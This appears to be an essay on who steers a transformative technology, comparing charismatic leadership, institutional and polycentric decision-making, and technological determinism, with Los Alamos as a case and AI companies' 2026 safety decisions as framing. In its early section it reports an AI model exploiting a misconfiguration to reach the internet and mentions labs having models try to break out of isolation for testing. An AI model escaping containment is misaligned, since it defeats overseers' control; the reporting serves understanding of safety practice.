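# Who steers a transformative technology: charismatic leaders, distributed decision-making, or no one

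## What steering a technology means, and three accounts of who does it

A technological transition is a period in which a new technology changes how a large part of humanity works, travels, trades or fights, as steam power and electricity did. Scholars have long disagreed about who directs such transitions. Some credit a few exceptional leaders, some credit institutions and the many people who act through them, and others think technology and competition leave very little for anyone to direct. The disagreement now matters in practice because a handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the heads of two of those companies have warned that people could lose control of these systems.

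On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced that the company would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, no particular incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment (getting a system to behave as people intend), and said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

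There is some evidence for attributing that decision to Amodei, to his company or to the market. Amodei announced it in an essay under his own name. But he acted for a company with a board and its own rules for catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In April, in a note on a revision of that policy, Anthropic (2026) had spelled out that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought fit. Competitors also influenced the decision, since Amodei judged the length of the delay by how close behind they were.

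### Five decisions under one word

It is hard to say who steers a technology, partly because "steering" covers at least five decisions: whether to build the technology, how fast, with what design, who may use it, and who gains from it. Different people can make each decision.

Whether to build a technology involves two decisions, one that each developer makes for itself and one about the whole field that no developer is in a position to make. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, and in 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Several of them aim at, or expect, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in most intellectual work. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*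 for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They added, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported, that OpenAI would rather never build it than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. OpenAI can't make that promise on behalf of xAI or a laboratory in China.

Executives seem to have more control over pace. In the same autumn as Anthropic's delay, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet, and resumed on 1 October with tighter controls, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. But executives' control over pace is incomplete. Weeks before Amodei's essay, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which Anthropic had invited to review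 internal data and interview staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI itself. That rate could come about without anyone at Anthropic choosing it, though someone could choose to restrain it. Amodei has proposed one such restraint, a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

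People lower in the organisation make the design decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, while its own strongest models try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. An executive can order that the system be secure, but engineers determine what that means in practice through a great many choices, most of which a chief executive will presumably never hear about.

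Companies also decide who may use a finished model. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it lacked time to meet its safety standards. Amodei has proposed legislation that would give part of this decision to authorities, who could block a release that posed unacceptable risks.

Hardly anyone directly decides who gains from a technology. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, in the largest public offering on record, and they rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence of what caused the rise. Still, shareholders gained a large amount of paper wealth on the same day as a decision about safety, and buyers and sellers determined how much. Who gains also depends on rules that other people propose for other reasons. Critics of Amodei's earlier call for regulation feared that tighter rules would restrict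 competition and give established companies more say over the industry's standards.

So a person can have firm control over one of these decisions and almost none over another, and anyone who claims that somebody "steers AI" needs to specify which decisions they mean.

### Weber's three grounds of authority

Holding a decision means, among other things, that other people carry it out. To explain why they do, most later writers start from the classification that the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) set out in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English version of part of his posthumous *Economy and Society*.

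Weber distinguished power from authority. Power is the probability that a person can carry out their will in a social relationship despite resistance, whatever the basis for that probability. Authority, which is narrower, exists where a given group of people will probably obey a person's command and at least to some degree accept that person's right to give it. In Weber's example, a big bank that can dictate terms to smaller banks has power over them, but it has authority only if they will obey its orders as orders, regardless of content. He thought that habit, affection and self-interest were not a reliable basis for rule, even in combination, and that every ruler therefore also tries to cultivate a belief in his own legitimacy.

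He distinguished three grounds for that belief. Under traditional authority, people obey a chief because long custom gives him his place, and the same custom limits what he can ask. Under legal-rational authority, they obey rules, and they obey an official only within the powers the rules give to that official's post. When the official leaves, those powers pass to the successor. Charismatic authority belongs to a particular person, whom others follow because they believe he or she has exceptional gifts.

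In everyday speech, charisma means something like personal magnetism. Weber instead defined it solely by how followers regard the leader. He included Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, among his examples while allowing that Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler, because people's obedience does not depend on whether the leader's gift is genuine. Recognition by followers makes the authority real, but charismatic leaders do not see it that way. Weber observed that no prophet has thought his calling depended on the opinion of the masses, and that charismatic leaders treat people who withhold recognition as failing in a duty.

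Because of this dependence, a leader who goes without success for long is likely to lose authority, especially if the followers stop benefiting. Weber's example was the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance after droughts, floods and defeats because these were signs that he lacked the quality that entitled him to rule. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000), a study of the physicist who directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, goes further, treating charisma as something that leader and followers produce together.

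A following of this pure kind has almost no organisation. Weber's charismatic leader summons disciples instead of appointing officials, and they have no careers, salaries, fixed areas of competence or rulebook. He settles disputes case by case. This lets the group act quickly and break with the past (Weber called charisma the greatest revolutionary force in periods bound by tradition), but it leaves no structure to carry on when the leader dies or fails. The remedy is routinization, which turns a leader's personal authority into offices, rules or inheritance. Thorpe and Shapin give the succession of bishops from the apostles, and of kings from kings, as the standard cases, and note that the authority weakens as it becomes part of an institution. A founder who writes personal convictions into a company charter to bind later chief executives is attempting the same thing.

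In this text Weber was classifying charismatic leaders, not recommending them, though people sometimes cite him as if he were. He wrote that sociological analysis "must abstain from value judgments", and he put berserkers and shamans on the same level as conventionally admired heroes and saviours. He also warned that the three types rarely occur in pure form. The head of an AI company, for example, has the right to give orders as chief executive, and may also have staff who joined because they believe in the leader personally. Outsiders can find it hard to tell these two sources of authority apart while the leader holds the post. They would have to ask what the staff would do if the leader lost the post, or if a stranger took it over.

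### The right to decide and the power to make it stick

Formal authority is the right to make a decision, and actual power is the ability to get it carried out. A person may have either without the other.

Anthropic's own policy is an example. In September 2023 the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped the commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gives the company's main reason, which is that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, so if Anthropic slowed down and the others did not, less careful developers would take the lead. The company doubted what a pause would achieve, not its right to pause. Nine months later it delayed a model anyway, by six weeks. Amodei estimates that American companies in the industry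 are rarely more than a few months apart. He had full control of his own company's training run but much less control over how fast the field moved.

This kind of argument calls for some caution, since a company that says it has no choice is also explaining why it should carry on. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, accepted that the collective problem was real. They also worried that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and pointed out that earlier versions of the policy had contained an escape clause, so the original promise had been less firm than many readers thought.

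People with no right to make a decision can still influence it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalled asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few such conversations, he claimed, the other companies almost always took more interest in the practice. If he is right, a few recruits can shift a rival's policy without having a vote on it, though he gave no figures and the story makes his own strategy look good.

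The distinction matters most for the bodies that companies set up to check their executives. Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a model may rest partly on a marginal assessment, which estimates how much risk the model adds given what competitors are doing. In that case, the report justifying the decision must be approved by the company's board and by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Williams and Freund described this rule as it stood in February, in version 3.0 of the policy; by July the current version was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The policy clearly gives the trustees the right to refuse. Whether they would ever use it with a competitor a few months behind is a matter of power, and can't be determined from the policy.

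### Three accounts of who steers

In the first account, leaders steer the technology. When nobody knows the rules, a trusted person can set a direction and get thousands of people to follow it faster than any committee could. On this view, a technology's course depends heavily on who happens to lead, and a transition goes well when the right person does.

A second account attributes steering to distributed decision-making, meaning any arrangement where no single person can settle the matter, such as boards, courts, legislatures, markets, scientific communities, and treaties. Its defenders hold that knowledge is spread across many people and that anyone with unchecked power will eventually make a serious mistake. They credit what looks like one leader's achievement mostly to the institutions that informed and corrected that leader.

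The third account is technological determinism, a family of claims that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In the version most relevant to AI, companies and states that decline a useful technology lose ground to competitors that adopt it, so the technology spreads regardless of what any of them prefer.

All three accounts can describe what happens, but only the first two can easily double as advice. Historians and social scientists can try to establish with evidence who does steer a technology, but evidence about the present can't settle the normative question of who should. Someone might think that a few executives set the course of AI and find this alarming, or want legislatures to set it and admit that so far they do not. Amodei and Altman both argue along these lines. Amodei called voluntary action by companies insufficient and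 asked for binding law, and Altman wrote that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI may become. Each was then deciding such things for his own company, and Altman's phrase leaves open who would speak for society and by what procedure.

Determinists answer the factual question of who steers a technology by saying that nobody does, or not to any extent that matters. If they are right, the normative question of who should steer does not arise, because it makes sense only if somebody could. For example, if a rival will supply the same technology on the same date, it is pointless to tell a board to slow it down and unfair to blame the board for not doing so.

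How much it removes depends on which of the five decisions competition settles. Amodei's position is mixed. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which comes close to determinism about whether to build. But he also insists that the size of the risk depends on the choices of builders and of the societies that govern them, which leaves design, use and at least some of the pace open to choice. Whether a pause is desirable matters mainly if one is feasible. In that case, the argument against pausing rests on its being undesirable, and a chief executive has no special standing to decide that for everyone else.

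## The case for charismatic leaders

The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle made the best-known case that leaders steer history. In lectures he gave in London in 1840 and published as *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*, he argued that the history of the world is at bottom the history of its great men, and that a country should find its ablest man and put him in charge. He rejected the view that the times produce the man, replying that some ages had badly needed a great man and had gone to ruin because none came.

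Carlyle offered almost no account of how one person moves so many others. Later defenders of the same view do better on this point.

### Breaking routine

Max Weber did not rank his types of authority, but he did argue for strong leaders with a popular mandate, including a directly elected president. He made this case in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in Munich in January 1919, and in newspaper articles about Germany's new constitution. He worried about bureaucracy because a good official takes pride in carrying out an order conscientiously even when he thinks it wrong. Weber thought administrations could not do without this discipline, but that it would be disastrous in the leader of a state, who has to choose goals and answer for them personally. In his view, the alternative to a leader with a party machine behind him was "leaderless democracy", or rule by professional politicians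 without a calling.

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter made a similar argument about business. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911) he described an economy that runs by habit, with each firm making roughly what it made last year. He argued that innovation comes from entrepreneurs, who carry out "new combinations", such as a new product or a new way of organising an industry. Entrepreneurs need not invent anything. Many inventions lie unused because acting on one means making decisions without the experience that guides ordinary business, and against the resistance of people used to the old way. Schumpeter thought that few people could do this, and that it took will more than intellect. By *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), however, he expected teams of trained specialists to make innovation routine, leaving entrepreneurs with little to do.

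Some technology investors still side with Schumpeter's earlier view. Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote the essay *Founder Mode* (2024) after hearing Brian Chesky of Airbnb describe how the standard advice to hire good people and leave them to it had served his company badly. Graham argued that professional managers deal only with the head of each department, while founders can work directly with anyone in the company. He thought that companies often run better when founders do this. He admitted that nobody had yet worked out what the method consists of, and that founders who can't delegate would use it as an excuse.

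An older argument is that founders should keep voting control of their companies. When Google went public in 2004, its founders kept shares with ten votes each and told investors in an open letter that this would protect long-term projects from pressure for quarterly results.

### What a trusted leader adds

These writers rely on several mechanisms, and the evidence for some is better than for others.

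A leader can give people a shared goal when no rule tells them what to do. Economists study this with a game in which the lowest effort by any one member determines how well the whole group does. Everyone does best if all work as hard as they can, but someone who works that hard alongside a single idler gets nothing, so doubt about the others is enough to make everybody idle. *The Economics of Effective Leadership* (Roberto Weber, 2015) describes an experiment in which groups almost always failed at this game for six rounds. The experimenters then paid some groups more for high effort, which raised effort to about 60 per cent of the maximum before it fell to around 20 per cent. Other groups got no extra money, but one member, picked at random, spoke to the rest before each round. Weber concludes from research of this kind that words can work as well as financial incentives, and sometimes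 better. The speakers knew nothing that the others did not, and could only change what people expected of each other. But because the experimenters picked them at random, the result supports having a leader much more than having a charismatic one.

A leader learns as a project goes along and may be tempted to change course, and followers who foresee this will hesitate to commit to the announced plan. *Leadership, coordination, and corporate culture* (Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp, 2013) models this problem and finds that a resolute leader solves it, because followers believe the leader will keep to the mission. But resoluteness also discourages followers from passing information upwards, so how resolute a leader an organisation needs depends on how much the followers know.

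Charismatic leaders can also act fast because they have no rulebook to follow. Graham describes a founder who skips the layers of management. Speed is an advantage when delay would do more harm than a mistake.

Belief also helps leaders recruit. People who join for a leader or a cause will accept conditions that a salary could hardly make up for, and early recruits attract others. A leader who depends on recruits also has to listen to them.

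Finally, a charismatic leader can be held responsible for failure. A committee can spread the blame so thinly that no member feels it, whereas Max Weber's elected leader stakes a career on the result. Schumpeter pointed out that entrepreneurs risk less, because the people who fund a failed venture lose their money, while the entrepreneur as such risks mostly reputation. Shares with extra votes protect a founder further, because the other shareholders can't dismiss him or her. So this argument supports leaders who can be removed, and is hard to reconcile with founder control.

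### Why followers believe a leader who could be exaggerating

All of this assumes that followers trust what the leader tells them. They have a reason not to, since a leader usually gains from their effort whether or not it is worth their while. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, the economist Benjamin Hermalin (1998) asked how rational people could voluntarily follow someone who has an incentive to mislead them.

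Roberto Weber illustrates the model with a boss and a worker who each decide whether to spend the weekend at the office. The weekend is equally likely to have high, moderate or low productivity, and only the boss knows which. The payoffs in the example represent each person's satisfaction.

| Productivity | Both work | Only one works: that person | Only one works: the other | Both relax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
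| High | 300 each | 150 | 250 | 100 each |
| Moderate | 150 each | 75 | 175 | 100 each |
| Low | 0 each | 0 | 100 | 100 each |

When weekend productivity is high, both people want to work whatever the other does, and when it is low, neither does. When it is moderate, each gets 150 if both work and 100 if both stay at home. But each does better by staying at home, whether the other works (175 against 150) or not (100 against 75). If the worker knew that productivity was moderate, he would stay at home. The boss could tell him that it is high, but he has good reason to doubt her, because on a moderate weekend she would get 175 if he believed her and worked while she went skiing.

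Suppose instead that she commits on Friday to coming in. She would never do that on a low weekend, when the work is worthless and coming in would leave her worse off, so her sacrifice persuades the worker that productivity is high or moderate, with equal chances. Joining her is then worth 225 to him on average (halfway between 300 and 150), and staying at home 212.5 (halfway between 250 and 175), so he joins her. Because she can foresee this, she also comes in on moderate weekends, when doing so gets her 150 instead of 100.

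The method works only if the worker lacks some information. Roberto Weber reports that Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund tested this with real payments. Workers who did not know the productivity followed a working boss 81 per cent of the time, compared with only a third of the time for those who did. On moderate weekends, the uninformed workers worked 64 per cent of the time, which benefited both them and the boss.

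Later experiments support leading by example more clearly than they support Hermalin's explanation of it. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2021), in *Leading-by-Example*, pooled experiments on contributions to a common fund and found that groups that first saw a leader contribute gave more, and kept doing so. But *Leadership in Teams*, which tested Hermalin's model directly, found that a leader's example worked more through reciprocity than through the information it conveyed. People seem to repay a leader who has made an effort. Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002), in *Leadership and Economic Theory*, objected that the model leaves out inspiration. In the model, a dull leader who works hard is as effective as an inspiring one who works equally hard.

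### Los Alamos

The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, is a good test of these ideas. It was large, technical and under military command, and many of its scientists later credited its success to Oppenheimer, the scientific director.

Lines of authority at the laboratory were unclear, and one post commander complained that he couldn't find a meaningful organisation chart. The site was an Army post, but a second fence inside it surrounded a Technical Area that the University of California ran under contract. Oppenheimer and a military post commander each headed part of the site, and both answered to General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers, who commanded the Manhattan Project. In May 1945 about half of the laboratory's workforce of some 2,200 were enlisted soldiers with technical skills, who took their daily orders from civilian scientists.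 According to Thorpe and Shapin, Groves wanted to put junior officers in charge of the soldiers who worked with explosives, but apparently gave up the idea after the chemist George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives programme, objected that the officers would know no more than the men. Rapid growth added to the confusion. Oppenheimer had first guessed that the job might need as few as six scientists plus support staff, but by June 1945 about 8,750 people lived on the site.

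Hardly anyone had expected Oppenheimer to cope with this. One friend said he couldn't run a hamburger stand. When the physicists Robert Wilson and John Manley pressed him early in 1943 to decide who would be in charge of what, he lost his temper and swore at them, and they decided to rely on him less for leadership. He had also agreed with Groves that the senior scientists would become Army officers, and had taken the physical for his own commission. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher threatened not to join on those terms, because people with military ranks would not be free to criticise their superiors. Oppenheimer passed on the warning that many others would also back out, and Groves gave way. Bacher's letter accepting his post included his resignation, effective the day the laboratory became military. Thorpe and Shapin conclude that the scientists helped to turn Oppenheimer into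 the champion they needed.

Colleagues later described how Oppenheimer led once he had grown into the role, and they hardly mentioned him giving orders. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, recalled that Oppenheimer understood everything that went on, from chemistry to the machine shop. Edward Teller thought Oppenheimer knew several hundred people well enough to understand what motivated them. According to the physicist Victor Weisskopf, he did not contribute many ideas, but he was in the room when somebody measured a new effect, and this made everyone feel part of it. David Hawkins, a philosopher who worked as an administrator at the laboratory, remembered him listening patiently to the start of a quarrel and then summing it up so that no disagreement remained.

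Oppenheimer's charisma helped to keep the organisation open rather than concentrate information and decisions in his hands. Groves insisted on compartmentalisation, under which people knew only what their own task required. He valued it for security and because it made scientists "stick to their knitting". The scientists wanted a weekly Colloquium where staff would hear what the other divisions were doing. Oppenheimer defended it to Groves, and they compromised by admitting people with scientific degrees and excluding most of the technicians and enlisted soldiers. When an Army security officer complained that a young soldier had sat on his desk, Oppenheimer told him that in this laboratory anybody could sit on anybody else's desk. Thorpe and Shapin's main finding is that Oppenheimer's personal authority upheld a collegial way of working where the official rules were unclear or favoured hierarchy.

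Los Alamos still had a hierarchy under Oppenheimer. In March 1945 the laboratory set up a committee to enforce the schedule for the plutonium bomb, after the Navy captain William Parsons had called for "ruthless, brutal people" with a mandate to crush opposition. Men other than Oppenheimer did the enforcing, and the scientists associated the pressure with them and the good spirit with him.

### Groves and the Army

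Groves's part is easy to underrate because physicists and academic historians have told most of the story. He picked Oppenheimer despite considerable opposition, and he supervised the technical work closely by telephone, teletype and frequent visits. Rabi admired Oppenheimer but found him indecisive, and thought Groves gave him backbone by providing a consistent policy. If Rabi was right, the commitment to one direction came largely from Groves. Thorpe and Shapin report that the historian Thomas Hughes stresses the Corps of Engineers' long experience with very large projects, and the example of companies such as Du Pont and General Electric, which had shown how to combine scientists, engineers and managers.

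Los Alamos was also only one site in a project that cost more than two billion dollars. The uranium and plutonium for the bombs came from vast plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, with which Oppenheimer had little to do. In an interview in the Harvard Gazette, *Closer look at 'father of atomic bomb'*, Shapin said that nobody can sensibly credit a project of this size to one person, but that if the bomb must have a single father, there was a case for Groves. Origins' *Oppenheimer*, a review of Thorpe's later book on the physicist, calls the two men's roles complementary, with Groves looking after secrecy, discipline and the timetable while Oppenheimer spoke for the scientists and won their trust. In Max Weber's terms, Groves had legal-rational authority and appointed Oppenheimer, who then acquired charismatic authority.

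Oppenheimer steered how the laboratory worked. The government had decided to build the bomb before he became director, and Shapin doubts that Oppenheimer could have done much to influence its use. Schweber (2003), in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, argues that Oppenheimer found it difficult to devise a compelling objective for a community that did not already have one when he took over. At Los Alamos, he made thousands of people share a goal that someone else had set. Los Alamos therefore supports the claim that a charismatic leader can make a complex organisation work, but gives little support to Carlyle's claim that such leaders choose the course of history.

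### Credit, judgement and succession

Sceptics suspect that people find charisma in whoever happens to succeed. Roberto Weber and his colleagues showed how this can happen using the weakest-link game, in which small groups usually manage to coordinate and large ones usually fail. They randomly assigned each group a leader, who gave a short speech. At first, effort rose in both small and large groups, and members rated the leaders equally. By the end, the small groups had mostly succeeded and the large ones had not, and members of the small groups rated their leaders almost 1.5 points higher on a nine-point scale. Members of the large groups were also willing to pay more to replace their leader. Outside the laboratory, American voters reward and punish state governors for the effects of changes in the world oil price.

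The testimony about Oppenheimer is open to the same suspicion. Thorpe and Shapin concede that they know of no use of the word "charisma" about him from before the bomb had worked. Weisskopf, for example, credited Oppenheimer with insisting on the Colloquium, although Bethe had proposed it at a meeting in May 1943. Thorpe and Shapin respond that security rules forbade personal journals, that some charismatic leaders fail, and that many separate witnesses tell a similar story. A young soldier's letter home, written the day after Hiroshima, already describes the unusual informality and the calls from "Oppy". This is decent evidence of how the scientists felt during the war, but it can't show that the bomb would have come later under another director. Statistical studies of leaders who die suddenly try to answer that sort of question.

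A more serious worry is that charisma has little to do with judgement. People form impressions of leaders very quickly. In one study that Roberto Weber cites, strangers rated the competence of candidates for the US Congress from photographs alone, and the candidate they rated higher had won about 70 per cent of the races. Too much charisma may also do harm. Medical Xpress' *Charismatic leaders* (2017) describes research in which Jasmine Vergauwe of Ghent University and her colleagues measured charisma with questions from a personality survey and suggested that organisations choose leaders with mid-range scores. *Beware the 'awestruck effect'* (2015), an account of work at the University of Cambridge, reports that followers who are in awe of a leader suppress their emotions and exchange less information.

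Hermalin (2023), in *At the Helm, Kirk or Spock?*, gives defenders of charismatic leaders a surprising reply. In his model, the leader knows how productive the followers' effort will be and can either present the facts or make an emotional appeal that leaves them out. Some followers respond to the emotion. The others, whom he calls sober, realise that a leader with good facts would have presented them, so an emotional appeal lowers their expectations. But it lowers them less when the leader is very charismatic, because such a leader uses emotional appeals even when the facts are fairly good.

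Hermalin half-jokingly describes charisma as "the ability to get away with concealing bad news". In one of Hermalin's illustrations, productivity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and half of the followers are sober, meaning that a leader's charm has no direct effect on them. A leader with a charisma of 0.6 makes an emotional appeal whenever productivity is below 0.4, so sober followers who hear the appeal expect productivity to be 0.2 on average. A leader with a charisma of 1.2 makes the appeal whenever productivity is below 0.8, so sober followers who hear it expect 0.4 and work twice as hard, and they rationally prefer this leader.

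However, if leaders must make an effort to learn the facts, the very charismatic ones don't bother, since they will rely on emotion anyway. In the same illustration, this happens above a charisma of about 0.77, on a scale that ends at 1.5. Hermalin still finds that a sufficiently charismatic leader who knows nothing can get more out of people than a knowledgeable one with no charisma. But his model assumes that productivity never falls below zero, so more effort always does some good. That assumption fits a charity drive better than a dangerous technology, where people could work very hard on something that should not go ahead.

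Defenders can still argue for choosing leaders carefully and surrounding them with people who challenge them, as Rabi challenged Oppenheimer. Max Weber wanted leaders to have more than charisma, including a sense of responsibility and a sense of proportion, but direct election does not reliably select for either. Germany's 1919 constitution provided for a directly elected president, and in 1933 the second president, Paul von Hindenburg, appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor.

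Nobody has a good general answer to the problem of succession. The best reply is that some jobs end, and that a charismatic leader can leave a working institution behind. Los Alamos carried on without Oppenheimer, and when he visited in 1963, its director, Norris Bradbury, introduced him as "Mr Los Alamos". A company's work has no set end. Its founder's extra votes may last much longer than the founder's grasp of the business, and the usual remedies, such as a stronger board or an expiry date for the votes, all take power away from the founder.

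Personal authority can also end abruptly while the leader is still alive. After the war Oppenheimer advised the government on nuclear weapons and opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the field, withdrew his security clearance after a hearing. Teller, who praised his leadership of Los Alamos on other occasions, spoke against him. According to *The Lessons of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, a review by G. Pascal Zachary in Issues in Science and Technology, Teller and the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, saw destroying Oppenheimer as the quickest way to break the opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer had helped them by being deceptive about his ties to members of the Communist Party. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had also urged the government to hold back, suffered nothing comparable.

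Admirers of charismatic leaders can cite the episode as evidence that such leaders matter, since his enemies plainly thought that he did. But his standing among physicists did not protect him from the officials who controlled his access to secrets, and his cause was easier to defeat because it depended so heavily on him. The government reversed the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

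## The case for distributed and institutional decision-making

Oppenheimer's opponents could defeat a policy by removing one man. Critics of charismatic leadership worry about this dependence on one person, and also about a leader who is wrong but whom nobody can remove. They offer two remedies that people often confuse.

Rules, courts and boards leave a decision with an officeholder, but limit what he or she may decide and give other people the right to object, overrule the decision or dismiss the officeholder. Markets, networks of local governments and citizens' assemblies spread the decision over many people. Either arrangement can exist without the other. American presidents hold office under a detailed constitution, but a president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. In the world market for tin, nobody holds an office, and thousands of buyers and sellers together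 determine who gets the metal.

### Binding the person in charge

The argument for institutions that constrain leaders is that every method of choosing leaders sometimes picks a bad one. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political thinkers should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule, as they had since Plato. On this view, boards should be able to restrain founders, even if this sometimes delays a brilliant one, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which founders are brilliant.

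The American political scientist Robert Dahl distinguished delegating authority from surrendering it in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture he gave in Chile and drew from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). People who delegate authority can take it back when they see fit, whereas people who surrender it have no remedy short of revolution. Officials can badly abuse delegated authority too, but the public then has a way to stop them. By this test, people who buy shares in a company whose founder holds most of the votes surrender their authority over it, although they can still sell their shares.

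Institutions can bind a leader only if someone else can enforce their rules. Anthropic wrote its own commitment to pause development and dropped it less than two and a half years later. A rule that a company can rewrite for itself is closer to a statement of intent. Even a leader who follows the rules can still decide badly, for example because he lacks information that other people have. The best-known argument for distributing decisions starts from that problem.

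### Knowledge that no centre can collect

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy. He wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant information, but that this information exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. He therefore judged economic systems by how fully they use what people already know.

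Hayek conceded that a well-chosen body of experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose them. He thought his contemporaries overrated scientific knowledge and looked down on knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper, for example, uses such knowledge to make a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and somebody in a factory knows which machine is idle. A planner can't get these facts from statistics, which lump together items whose differences in place and quality may matter to the decision. Hayek therefore wanted to leave the decision to the "man on the spot". His planner would hear too little even if everybody reported conscientiously, whereas the resolute leader in the model by Bolton and his colleagues hears too little because followers stop passing information up.

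The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek argued that he can get this information from prices. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Users who know nothing about the cause use less tin, and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive, so their users cut back too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction without anyone ordering them to.

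Prices are much worse at conveying danger. A price reflects what buyers will pay and what sellers must spend, so it leaves out harm to anyone else. If a company trains a model that endangers the public, that danger doesn't raise the price of its product, so the price gives customers no reason to use less of it. Hayek also had in mind competition among many separate planners. He described the delegation of planning to organised industries, or monopoly, as a halfway house that few people like when they see it, and a field with about five frontier developers is closer to that than to the market for tin. His argument is strong against having one authority decide how hospitals, farms and schools use AI, but weaker when a company is deciding whether to train a more dangerous model, because much of the relevant knowledge is scientific.

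### Many centres of decision

*Beyond Markets and States* (2010), the published version of Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture in economics, reviews half a century of research into groups that manage shared problems without relying on a market or a single government. Her husband, Vincent Ostrom, had introduced the idea of polycentric governance with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren in 1961. In a polycentric system, several partly independent centres make decisions, and none has authority over all the others. Reformers of the time thought the many local governments in American metropolitan areas were chaotic and wanted to merge them. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that only evidence could show whether many centres form a working system.

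During the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom's team compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago, St Louis and other cities. They never found a large centralised department that outperformed the smaller ones. Across 80 metropolitan areas, departments rarely duplicated each other's services. But police work was more efficient where only a few producers supplied radio communications and crime laboratories. The evidence therefore favoured centralising some tasks and leaving others local.

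Ostrom is best known for her work on common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and groundwater. These are hard to keep people out of, and whatever one user takes is lost to the rest. Conventional theory predicts that users will ruin such a resource unless an outside authority imposes rules. Ostrom tested this with Roy Gardner and James Walker in a laboratory game. Eight people each divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return depended on how much everyone put in. If each player pursued only their own gain, the group would put 64 tokens into the shared resource, though it would earn considerably more by putting in 36. Groups that could not talk put in even more than 64. Groups that could talk face to face often agreed on a plan and kept to it, although nothing enforced their promises, and they earned far more. Groups whose members could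 fine each other but not talk used fines so freely that their net earnings suffered. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines reached 90 per cent of the best possible result.

Rules imposed from outside sometimes worked less well than discussion. In a similar game in Colombia, researchers let forest users from five villages discuss what to do. In five other villages, they imposed the ideal limit on harvesting, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Villagers under the imposed limit harvested more than those who had discussed what to do.

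Ostrom then tried to find the rules that successful communities had in common, and gave up because they varied too much from place to place. She did find more general conditions that long-lasting systems met and failed ones did not:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also pay more.
- Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
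- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
- People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises the users' right to make rules.
- Where the resource is part of a larger system, local bodies sit within larger ones.

Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed over 100 studies that checked these conditions, and two-thirds of the studies supported them.

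Ostrom extended the argument to climate change in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010). She agreed that the world needed a treaty, but thought that doing nothing until governments signed one would maximise the risk for everybody. Households, cities and states could start at once, partly because many measures also benefit the people who take them. Insulation, for example, cuts a family's heating bill. The mayors of 1,026 American cities had already promised to reduce emissions, and ten states had joined a market in emission allowances for power plants.

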